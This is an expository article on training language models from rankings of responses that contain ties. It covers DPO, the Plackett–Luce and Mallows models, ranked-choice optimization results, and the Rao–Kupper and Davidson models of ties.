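# Training language models on rankings with ties

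## What do rankings with ties look like, and what happens when they are cut into pairs?

A ranking with ties is an ordered list of groups. Items in the same group are tied, and every item in an earlier group ranks above every item in a later one. Sports tables often have this form, and so do many of the judgements that developers collect to train language models. A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. In preference training, a developer samples several responses to the same prompt, has people or software judge them, and adjusts the model to make responses like the better ones more likely. Often the judge finds one response best, another worst, and a couple in between about equally good.

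Most training methods cannot use a ranking with ties directly. They take pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so the developer cuts the ranking into pairs and discards the tied ones. Suppose a judge ranks four responses to one prompt, putting A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Four responses make six pairs, and five of them have a winner: A beats B, A beats C, A beats D, B beats D, and C beats D. The sixth pair, B and C, is tied, so the developer discards it.

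### From scores to a training loss

Learning from a comparison requires a formula for how probable that comparison was. The usual starting point is a score, a number that a model assigns to a response given its prompt, with higher numbers for better responses. The exponential of the score is the response's weight. In the Bradley–Terry model, one response beats another with probability equal to its weight over the sum of the two weights:

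$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad w_i = e^{r_i},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Let A have weight 4, B and C weight 2 each, and D weight 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/6, and A beats D with probability 4/5. Multiplying all four weights by ten would change nothing, because only their ratios matter. In terms of scores, only differences matter.

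The older way of using this formula, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to assign scores that make the recorded comparisons probable. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to a fixed copy called the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

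For a prompt $x$, write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy assigns to response $y$. The second stage of the older method looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much straying from the reference costs. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce the top-scoring response every time. With it, the best policy is the reference policy, reweighted towards high scores:

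$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

This holds because the objective simplifies to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the first term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The awkward quantity here is $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every response the model could conceivably write, far too many to go through. But solving the formula for the score gives

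$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and in this form $Z(x)$ does no harm. It depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores. The constant cancels. (In terms of weights, it multiplies every weight for that prompt by the same factor.)

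Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore takes as its score $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters under training. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\right),$$

averaged over all the pairs in the data. The penalty no longer appears as a term of its own. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the reference policy inside the score now does that work implicitly.

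When training starts from the reference policy, every score is 0, every weight is 1, and every comparison has probability one half. Each training step then raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is larger when the current scores give more probability to the wrong outcome, so a pair contributes little once the scores make the right outcome likely. A response's weight is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\beta$, so the weights in the example can correspond to very large changes in the policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 4 means that the policy assigns A about a million times ($4^{10}$) the probability that the reference policy does. In a text of several hundred words, small changes in the probability of each word can multiply to a ratio this large.

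The derivation uses Bradley–Terry only at the end. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the formula for the score follows from the penalised objective alone. Another model of comparisons or rankings can therefore replace Bradley–Terry, as long as it also depends only on differences between scores. The restriction to pairs with a clear winner comes from Bradley–Terry rather than from DPO's way of scoring responses. Everything that follows about rankings relies on being able to make this replacement.

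### Where the rankings come from

Judges often rank several responses to a prompt at once because this yields more judgements for the time spent reading the prompt, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) observe in *LiPO*. An early and well-documented case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labelers. A labeler rated each response from 1 to 7, then ranked all four to nine responses to the prompt. The labeling interface encouraged ties where two responses seemed similar in quality. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs, depending on the number of responses. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs and trained the reward model on the rest.

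Rating scales produce ties even when the labeler sees a difference between the responses. If a labeler rates nine responses on a seven-point scale, at least two must get the same rating. When a developer builds a ranking from ratings, some of its ties will therefore come more from the coarseness of the scale than from the responses.

Language models now do much of this judging too, and those that assign grades have the same problem with coarse scales. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) notes that popular judge models such as GPT-4 can also rank the same responses inconsistently. Devine repeats the ranking several times and trains only on responses that the judge ranks consistently. One could also treat two responses that keep swapping places as tied, although inconsistent rankings are weaker evidence of equality than a tie reported by the judge.

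Automatic checkers produce the most ties. For a math problem with one correct answer, a checker sorts responses into right and wrong, and all the responses within each group tie. Unit tests, small checks that run a program and compare its output with the expected output, allow finer grades. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Of eight programs that a model wrote for one problem, two passed every test, three passed 60 percent of the tests, and three passed none. Eight programs make 28 pairs, of which 21 have a clear winner and 7 are ties, so cutting this ranking into pairs loses a quarter of the pairs. With three right and five wrong answers to a math problem, 15 pairs have a clear winner and 13 are ties.

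Responses may fall into only a few levels even when the tests allow many. Every APPS problem in the same work allows at least three distinct pass rates, and the median problem allows 11. But when the untrained model wrote eight programs for each of 400 problems, only 17.8 percent of the problems had three or more levels. The paper also states that 47 percent had at least two levels, which would leave more than half with all eight programs tied and no clear pair to train on. That figure seems to conflict with a table in the same paper, which lists 329 of the 400 problems as having two levels.

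Developers of large models have often gone further than dropping exact ties. Chen and colleagues cite the 2024 reports on Llama 3 and Qwen2. Meta's Llama 3 team trained on pairs in which the chosen response was better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses. Alibaba's Qwen2 team sampled several responses and kept only the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Under the Qwen2 rule, only A and D from the example would be used in training, as a single pair, and B and C would be dropped.

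### What the five pairs leave out

With weights 4, 2, 2 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model assigns these probabilities to the five clear pairs:

| Comparison | Probability |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 4/6 |
| A beats C | 4/6 |
| A beats D | 4/5 |
| B beats D | 2/3 |
| C beats D | 2/3 |

Their product is 64/405, or about 0.158. Pairwise training adds up the negative logarithms of these five numbers, which come to about 1.85, and changes the policy so that the sum goes down. (InstructGPT's loss also divides by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine responses does not outweigh a prompt with four.)

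The product has no term comparing B with C. The tie still has a weak indirect effect, because B and C have the same record against A and D. If the weights of A and D stay fixed, the product is largest when B and C both have weight 2. But if B's weight rises to 3 and C's falls to 4/3, the model gives B a 69 percent chance of beating C, even though the judge ranked them level. The product falls only from 0.158 to 0.147. If the judge had compared only B and C and found them level, there would be no product to calculate and no training signal.

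The product also treats the five comparisons as independent, though they all come from one reading of four texts. A and D each appear in three pairs. If the labeler misread A and overrated it, the mistake affects three of the five comparisons. The comparison between A and D also adds little, because in any consistent ranking A must beat D if A beats B and B beats D.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the comparisons from one ranking were strongly correlated and each response could appear in as many as eight pairs. They solved the problem by training on all the pairs from a prompt in one step, which also saved computing time because the model had to process each response only once. The loss was still a sum of separate pair terms.

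If A, B and D are compared in three independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, the results can form a circle in which A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. With the weights above, this circle has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or about 0.09, and the circle in the other direction has the same probability. The pairwise model therefore places about 18 percent of its probability on results that no ranking of these three responses could produce. This is why 0.158, a product of pair probabilities, is not the probability of the judge's ranking. Assigning a probability to a whole ranking requires a different model, such as Plackett–Luce, which builds the order by repeatedly choosing the best remaining item. Experiments are needed to determine how much a trained policy loses when its developer cuts rankings into pairs.

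### How many rankings there are

Four items have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict rankings, orders in which no two items are tied. Allowing ties raises the total to 75: the 24 strict rankings, 36 with three levels (one pair tied, as in the example), 14 with two levels, and one with all four items tied. Mathematicians call these totals the Fubini numbers, which are 1, 3, 13, 75, and 541 for one to five items. An InstructGPT labeler might face nine responses, which have 362,880 strict rankings and just over seven million rankings if ties are allowed.

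This growth is one reason for using pairs instead. In *Mixed-Variate Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2014) wanted to model survey answers in which people ranked categories and sometimes liked two equally. They judged it intractable to model such rankings directly, because ten categories can be ranked in over a hundred million ways. Instead, they modelled each pair separately as a win for the first category, a win for the second, or a tie. This keeps the ties but, as they acknowledge, doesn't guarantee that the results form a consistent ranking. For example, four items make six pairs, whose outcomes can combine in 729 ways, and only 75 of those combinations are rankings.

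Ties are difficult because the modeler must first decide what a tie means. A large number of possible rankings does not by itself make the probability of one ranking hard to compute. The number of strict rankings also grows quickly with the number of items, but Plackett–Luce gives the probability of each one as a short product.

### Three readings of a tie

A judge may tie B and C because they found them equally good. The tie is then evidence about the two responses, and the loss should bring their scores together. If the policy gives B a 69 percent chance of beating C, training should move that probability toward 50 percent.

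Alternatively, one of B and C is better, but the record does not show which. The seven-point scale may have been too coarse to capture the difference, or the labeler may have stopped sorting after picking the best and the worst. The true ranking could then be either A > B > C > D or A > C > B > D, so the loss should not penalize a policy for favouring either B or C. One way to achieve this is to use the marginal likelihood, which is the sum of the probabilities of all strict rankings compatible with the data. The statisticians Rao and Kupper, whose 1967 model Chen and colleagues build on, took a view between these two interpretations. They supposed that a judge declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold of perception. B and C then do differ, but probably not by much, so the tie is still some evidence that their scores should be close.

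The judge may also be unable to compare B with C at all. Suppose a problem has four tests. Program B passes the first two, program C passes the last two, and program E passes only the first. B is better than E because it passes the same test and one more. C passes tests that both B and E fail and fails a test that both of them pass, so without some view on which tests matter, C is neither better nor worse than either. These comparisons form a partial order, a consistent set of comparisons that leaves some pairs open. No ranking with ties can represent it, because C would have to be level with both B and E, while B stands above E. If programs are scored by the number of tests they pass, B and C both get 50 percent and look like an ordinary tie. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu and colleagues group programs that have the same pass rate, even if they pass different tests, and their loss makes no comparison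 inside a group.

Each reading of a tie needs a different loss, and the data rarely records which one the judge meant. InstructGPT's labelers could mark a tie when two outputs seemed about equally good. For the final evaluations, they were also instructed to mark a tie when two similarly helpful outputs were untruthful or harmful in different ways and the task did not make clear which would do more harm. Both kinds of tie look the same in the data. A loss that pulls the two scores together suits the first kind, but with the second it would train the model to treat the outputs as equal when the labeler never said they were.

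## How is a probability assigned to a full ranking?

Most losses for rankings with ties build on a model of rankings without ties, usually the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on until only one is left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still available. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, traces the model to an axiom about choice by R. Duncan Luce and to Robin Plackett's analysis of permutations.

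In the running example, A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 2 and 1. The judge ranked B and C level, but Plackett–Luce needs a strict ranking. Suppose the developer breaks the tie arbitrarily and records the order A, B, C, D. The judge picks A from all four with probability 4/9, then B from the remaining three with probability 2/5, then C over D with probability 2/3:

$$\frac{4}{9} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{16}{135} \approx 0.119.$$

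For $K$ responses, numbered from best to worst, the general formula is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{w_k + w_{k+1} + \dots + w_K}.$$

*Mult-DPO* (2026), which deals with recommender systems, also writes the probability of a full ranking as a product. Each factor is the probability of choosing the next item from those left, so the last factor, with only one item left, is always 1.

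With two responses, Plackett–Luce is the same as the Bradley–Terry model. The two models also agree on any single pair in a longer list: across all 24 strict rankings of the four responses, those with A above B have a total probability of 4/6. The models differ in how they combine pairs. If the six pairs are independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, the probability that all six match the order A, B, C, D is 0.079, and the probability that the results contain a circle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) is 0.52. Under Plackett–Luce, circles have probability zero because every series of choices produces a ranking.

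### The same model as a race

Each response can be pictured as having an alarm clock that rings once, at a random time. The times follow exponential distributions whose rates are the weights, so A's clock rings after 1/4 of a minute on average, B's and C's after 1/2, and D's after 1. The responses are ranked in the order their clocks ring, with the earliest first.

The probability that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the first Plackett–Luce factor. Exponential clocks are memoryless, so a clock's remaining wait has the same distribution however long it has been running. After A's clock rings, the clocks of B, C and D therefore behave as if they had just started, and the second factor follows in the same way as the first.

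A ringing time $T_i$ with rate $w_i$ is a standard exponential variable $E_i$ divided by $w_i$. Since $w_i = e^{r_i}$, taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log T_i = r_i + G_i, \qquad G_i = -\log E_i,$$

where $G_i$ follows what statisticians call the standard Gumbel distribution. An early ring corresponds to a high value of $r_i + G_i$. Plackett–Luce is therefore also the model of a judge who perceives each score with independent Gumbel noise and sorts the responses by the result. Either way, exact ties have probability zero, since two clocks never ring at the same instant.

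*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) connects the race to the Cox model, which medical statisticians use to study survival times. Nagpal's "utility" corresponds to the ringing time here. A clock's hazard is its rate of ringing at a given moment if it has not rung yet. The Cox model lets hazards change over time but keeps the ratio between any two of them constant. If all the clocks speed up and slow down together, the ranking probabilities stay the same.

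The constant ratio limits which preferences the model can represent. If many judges rank a response first and many others rank it last, its clock would need a higher hazard early in the race and a lower one later, compared with a response that everyone finds acceptable. Nagpal warns that, for this reason, Plackett–Luce and related methods, including DPO, will probably misestimate preferences on polarizing subjects. Nagpal argues this from the mathematics and reports no experiment.

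### Training a policy on a ranking

The appendix of the original DPO paper contains a version for full rankings. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy's scores $s_\theta(x,y)$ into the Plackett–Luce formula. The unknown constant $Z(x)$ cancels at each step, just as it does for a pair. The loss for one ranking is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left[ s_\theta(x,y_k) - \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_\theta(x,y_j)} \right].$$

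Search engine researchers call this the ListMLE loss and use it to train models that order documents for a query. Their version uses the ranking model's score where listwise DPO uses the policy's log ratio. "MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimation, since minimizing the loss maximizes the probability of the recorded rankings.

The gradient shows how the loss changes the policy. A training step moves the parameters in the direction

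$$\beta \sum_{m=1}^{K} c_m \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_m \mid x), \qquad c_m = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{w_m}{w_k + \dots + w_K}.$$

The coefficient $c_m$ is the push on the response in place $m$, and each choice in the series contributes to it. A choice pushes the response that the judge picked up by the probability that the model gave to the other options. It pushes those options down by the same total amount, split in proportion to their weights. In the example, the first choice pushes A up by 5/9, and pushes B, C and D down by 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

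The pushes always add up to zero. The top response always gets an upward push and the bottom one a downward push. Responses in the middle can get either, because they are passed over in the early choices and picked in a later one. A middle response whose score is too high for its place gets a downward push even if it ranks above several others.

These pushes act on log-probabilities, but a response's probability can still move in the opposite direction to its push, because all the responses share the same parameters and the loss depends only on differences between scores.

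### What an arbitrary tie-break adds

The table compares the pushes from pairwise training on the five clear pairs with those from Plackett–Luce training on each of the two possible tie-breaks. All three cases use the weights 4, 2, 2 and 1.

| Response | Five clear pairs | Order A, B, C, D | Order A, C, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.87 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| B | 0 | +0.38 | −0.29 |
| C | 0 | −0.29 | +0.38 |
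| D | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

Pairwise training leaves B and C unchanged because each loses to A and beats D, and the two effects cancel. Plackett–Luce training on the ranking A, B, C, D pushes B up and C down, although the judge found no difference between them. If B's weight rises to 3 and C's falls to 4/3, the probability of the recorded ranking rises from 0.119 to 0.138. Under the pairwise loss, the same change makes the data less probable. So a developer who switches from pairs to full rankings by breaking ties adds a false preference between B and C, where the pairwise data had none.

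How much harm this does depends on how the developer breaks ties. If they flip a coin, the two orders are equally likely, and the average push on both B and C is a small +0.04. Over many repetitions the false preferences would cancel. But a dataset usually contains only one ranking of a given set of responses, and a large model can memorize its accidental order. A fixed rule, such as keeping tied responses in the order the software stored them in, is worse if that order correlates with a property such as length or which model wrote the response, because the policy would then learn a preference for that property.

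### Luce's axiom and near-duplicates

Plackett–Luce has another limitation, which affects even rankings without ties. It assumes Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two items do not depend on the other items available. If A has weight 4 and B has weight 2, a judge picks A twice as often as B, whether the alternatives are C and D or a hundred other responses. This is because the total weight cancels when one probability is divided by the other.

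Near-duplicates break the axiom. Suppose a user asks for a short poem, and the candidates are X, which rhymes, and Y, in free verse. Half the judges prefer each. If we add a third response, X′, identical to X except for one comma, the judges who like free verse still pick Y, and the others split their votes evenly between X and X′. Adding X′ changes the odds between X and Y from 1:1 to 1:2. With the original weights, Plackett–Luce would predict that each of the three poems wins a third of the time.

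Y wins 50 percent of direct comparisons with X, but fitting the model to these judgements distorts that figure. If the data contains only each judge's favorite, the best fit gives Y twice the weight of X, which implies that Y would win 67 percent. If the data contains full rankings, with the two rhymed poems in random order, the best fit gives Y about 0.78 times the weight of X, which implies 44 percent. Near-duplicates matter in practice because developers often sample all the responses to a prompt from one model for preference training.

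The noisy-score version gives each response its own independent noise, even though a judge's opinions of X and X′ rise and fall together. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) mention an alternative from economics, the nested logit model, in which the noise terms of related options can be correlated, but they do not train a policy with it.

### Mallows models

The main alternative to Plackett–Luce starts from a whole ranking. A Mallows model has a central ranking $\mu_0$ and makes any other ranking $\mu$ less likely the further it lies from the center:

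$$P(\mu) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\,\mu_0)}}{\sum_{\mu'} \phi^{\,d(\mu',\,\mu_0)}}.$$

Here $d$ is a distance between rankings, and the dispersion $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1. Almost all the probability is on the central ranking when $\phi$ is near 0, and every ranking is equally likely when $\phi$ is 1. A common choice for $d$ is Kendall's distance, the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D and $\phi = 1/2$, the central ranking has probability 0.203, the ranking with B and C swapped has half of that, and the complete reversal, at a distance of 6, has 0.003. Another choice is Spearman's distance, the sum of the squared differences between each item's positions in the two rankings. Reversing three items gives a Kendall distance of 3 and a Spearman distance of 8.

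A Mallows model doesn't solve the problem of ties, because its central ranking is strict and must put either B or C ahead. Its attraction is that the dispersion can vary with the prompt. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, point out that people agree about the sum of 1 and 1 but not about the best American city to live in, and that ordinary DPO makes no allowance for this. The version of their loss that uses Spearman's distance is

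$$-\log \sigma\left(-2 \log \phi(x)\, \left[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\right]\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with an extra factor for each prompt. When $\phi(x)$ is about 0.61, the factor equals 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. As $\phi(x)$ approaches 1, the factor falls to zero and the pair has hardly any influence. The ranking model serves only to derive the loss, and training still uses pairs.

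Nobody knows $\phi(x)$ in advance, so the method estimates it from the entropy of the language model's next-word predictions, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible words. Entropy only roughly tracks human disagreement, since it can also be high when an answer that everyone accepts could be phrased in many ways. Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked the estimate against the true dispersion in a synthetic experiment. They report that adding the factor to other methods raised a fine-tuned Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate by nearly 2 percent.

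### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng combine these ideas in a general method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. A developer picks a model of how people choose from a list, uses the policy's scores as its inputs, and trains the policy to make the recorded choices more probable. The choice model may depend on the prompt and the list only through the scores, and its likelihood must have simple gradients. The recorded choice can be a single best response or a top-$k$ list, which ranks the best $k$ responses and leaves the rest unordered.

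Their utility-based loss uses Plackett–Luce, which economists call the multinomial logit model when the judge picks only one item. For a single best response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the first Plackett–Luce factor. *STAIF* uses the same form to compare one good response with several bad ones. For a top-$k$ list, the loss keeps the first $k$ factors. In the example, the single-best record shows only that A beat the other three, which has probability 4/9, so the developer doesn't have to break the tie between B and C. A top-2 record would require breaking the tie, because either B or C has to take second place.

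The rank-based loss comes from a Mallows model with a less common distance, the reverse major index, which leads to simple choice probabilities. If the central ranking places $d$ of the listed responses above a given response, the probability of picking that response is proportional to $\phi^d$. With $\phi = 1/2$ and the central ranking A, B, C, D, the probabilities of picking A, B, C and D from the full list are 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. In a choice between two responses, the better one is picked with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, or 2/3 here, however large the difference in quality.

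This model breaks Luce's axiom, but in a way that doesn't help with duplicates. If X ranks above Y, Y has a 1/3 chance of winning against X alone. Adding a copy of X just below the original lowers that chance to 1/7. Under Plackett–Luce with the same starting odds, it would fall only to 1/5.

The loss for a single best response is $-\log \phi(x)$ times the number of responses that score higher than the judge's choice. A count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each yes-or-no comparison with a logistic function of the score difference:

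$$-\log \phi(x) \sum_{i \neq w} \sigma\left(s_\theta(x,y_i) - s_\theta(x,y_w)\right).$$

For a top-$k$ list, the loss compares each ranked response with the next one, with more weight on comparisons near the top, and compares the last ranked response with all the unranked ones. If the top-2 list from the four responses is A then B, the comparison of A with B has a weight of 3, and the comparisons of B with C and B with D each have a weight of 1.

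The smoothing makes the size of score differences matter again, so the training loss no longer depends only on the order of the scores. Training steps under Plackett–Luce are largest when the policy is confidently wrong, but under the smoothed rank-based loss they are largest when two scores are close and shrink when the policy's scores strongly contradict the data. This limits the damage from mislabeled comparisons, but it also makes the policy's confident mistakes slow to correct.

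### How well ranked choice training worked

Tang and Feng took about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had the model under training write five responses to each. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored and ranked the responses, so the rankings contain no human judgements. Ordinary DPO trained on the best and worst of the five. The tests were AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts, with responses from GPT-4 Turbo as opponents), Arena-Hard (500 technical prompts, against an older GPT-4) and the preferred responses in UltraFeedback's own test set. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as win rates in percent:

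| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-2 list | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| SimPO | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| Plackett–Luce, single best | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top 2 | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows, best and worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
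| Mallows, single best | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows, top 2 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

SimPO is a method related to DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference policy. Seven other baselines, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, did no better than DPO on any of the four measures.

In the main comparison, the Mallows loss on top-2 lists scored almost 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. After adjusting for length, the gain is 0.7 points, about the size of the sampling error, so longer responses may explain much of the raw improvement. Most of the raw improvement also didn't come from the rankings, since the Mallows loss scored 8.5 points higher than DPO when both used only the same best and worst responses. For Plackett–Luce, adding the second-place response to the single best made almost no difference.

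The best evidence that whole rankings help comes from comparing Plackett–Luce on top-2 lists with DPO on all seven pairs that such a list implies. Both losses used the same information and the same scores, but Plackett–Luce did better on every measure, by 6 to 12 points, and trained in 3.5 hours instead of 11.5. However, splitting the lists into pairs multiplied the number of training examples, and each response appeared in several of them. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a reward model overfit when they shuffled such pairs into one dataset. Part of the gap may come from this repetition, which a developer could avoid while keeping the pairwise loss.

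The Arena-Hard results for the Llama model changed when GPT-5-mini judged the responses. The model scored 25.8 percent with the Mallows top-2 loss and 25.9 percent with DPO, and both Plackett–Luce versions scored slightly below DPO. Results for the other two base models were mixed under the original judge. For Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows top-2 loss beat DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost by 2.4 points after adjustment for length. For Mistral-7B, it beat DPO both before the adjustment (37.6 to 19.9) and after it (29.6 to 23.3), but tied with DPO on Arena-Hard, where SimPO did best.

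Longer rankings did not help much either. With the Mallows loss and five responses, lists of one, two, three and four places gave AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 51.2, 53.0, 52.6 and 51.1 percent, all within sampling error of each other. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and add noise. This fits how they built the data. The five responses came from one model, and sorting them by reward score puts even nearly equal ones in a strict order, much as an arbitrary tie-break does.

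### Two later studies

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, proposed a loss that separates two distributions instead of using the probability of a ranking. One distribution gives more weight to responses in high places and the other to responses in low places. The loss measures how far apart they are with an f-divergence, a type of measure that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With four responses, second place gets 33 percent of the weight in the high distribution and 8 percent in the low one, while third place gets 17 and 28 percent. Two tied responses would therefore get different weights, depending on the order in which the developer listed them.

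The best versions beat both listwise DPO and the Mallows loss on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. One version won 55 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons against the untrained Llama 8B model, and listwise DPO won 49 percent. Haldar and colleagues also compared listwise DPO with pairwise DPO over the same number of training steps. They measured how well a model's own probabilities reproduced the reward model's ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the smallest Qwen model, the figure rose from 0.03 before training to 0.100 with pairs and 0.113 with full rankings. The difference is consistent across the models they tried, but small. They had removed rankings in which neighboring responses had similar scores, so the data contained few near-ties.

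In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) avoided ties by having a language model add errors to an accurate video description one at a time, producing a chain of captions. Each caption keeps all the errors of the one before, so the order is always clear. They then trained two models that take video as input, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with listwise DPO on whole chains and with pairwise DPO on the top two captions of each chain. With both losses, the models lost the ability to write properly unless an additional term rewarded predicting the text of good captions.

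A judge model rated the relevance of descriptions of PE-Video clips from 1 to 10. Compared with pairwise DPO, listwise DPO raised PerceptionLM's average from 7.57 to 7.67 and Qwen's from 7.33 to 7.46. Qwen's gain almost disappeared when the researchers froze the part of the model that processes images. On VDC, a separate captioning benchmark, PerceptionLM improved slightly and Qwen did not. People who compared captions for 100 videos preferred the listwise model's caption 56 percent of the time. If each video received one vote, chance could easily produce that split.

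The pairwise model was trained on only two captions from each chain, so these comparisons mix the effect of the loss with the effect of more data. Blume and colleagues also trained on every pair in the chain, with a loss that penalizes only pairs in the wrong order. The results were close to those with Plackett–Luce. Relevance ratings were about 0.1 lower for both models. Descriptiveness ratings were equal for PerceptionLM and slightly lower for Qwen, but Qwen was slightly better at putting events in the right order.

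## How can training account for a tie between two responses?

A developer can treat a tie as a possible outcome with its own probability, instead of breaking the tie or discarding the pair. Statisticians proposed two models that do this around 1970. Both depend only on the difference between two scores, so either can replace the Bradley–Terry model in DPO. They cover only two responses at a time, so ties among three or more require a further extension.

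### A threshold for winning

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model adds one rule to the noisy-score version of Plackett–Luce. The judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie. The difference between the two Gumbel noise terms follows the logistic distribution, so

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \alpha) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + \nu w_2}, \qquad \nu = e^{\alpha}.$$

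The tie gets whatever probability the two wins leave over:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\, w_1 w_2}{(w_1 + \nu w_2)(w_2 + \nu w_1)}.$$

In the race between alarm clocks, a response wins only if the other response's clock takes more than $\nu$ times as long to ring. If $\nu = 2$ and its clock rings after 10 seconds, the other clock must still be silent at 20 seconds.

B and D from the running example have weights 2 and 1. With $\nu = 2$, B wins with probability 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, D wins with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and they tie with probability 0.3. Two responses of equal weight tie with probability $(\nu - 1)/(\nu + 1)$, which is one third when $\nu = 2$. When $\nu = 1$, the threshold is zero, ties have probability zero, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

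### A tie as a third option

In this example B is 2.5 times as likely to win as to lose, although its weight is only twice D's. That breaks Luce's axiom, under which the odds should equal the ratio of the weights. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a model in 1970 that keeps the axiom. As Chen and colleagues explain, he added the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, the square root of their product. The three outcomes then have probabilities proportional to

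$$w_1, \qquad w_2, \qquad \nu\sqrt{w_1 w_2}.$$

Here $\nu$ again controls how common ties are, but on a different scale from Rao and Kupper's. For B and D with $\nu = 1$, the three terms are 2, 1 and 1.414. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.453 that B wins, 0.227 that D wins and 0.320 that they tie. Equal responses tie with probability $\nu/(\nu + 2)$, which is again one third when $\nu = 1$. One can treat the tie as a third candidate whose score is the average of the other two plus a constant.

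The models differ most when the two responses have very different weights. Suppose a developer sets each model's constant so that responses of equal weight tie half the time. If one response has 100 times the weight of the other, the probability of a tie is 2.6 percent under Rao–Kupper and 16.5 percent under Davidson. With enough repeated judgements of such unequal pairs, a developer could learn which model fits the judges better.

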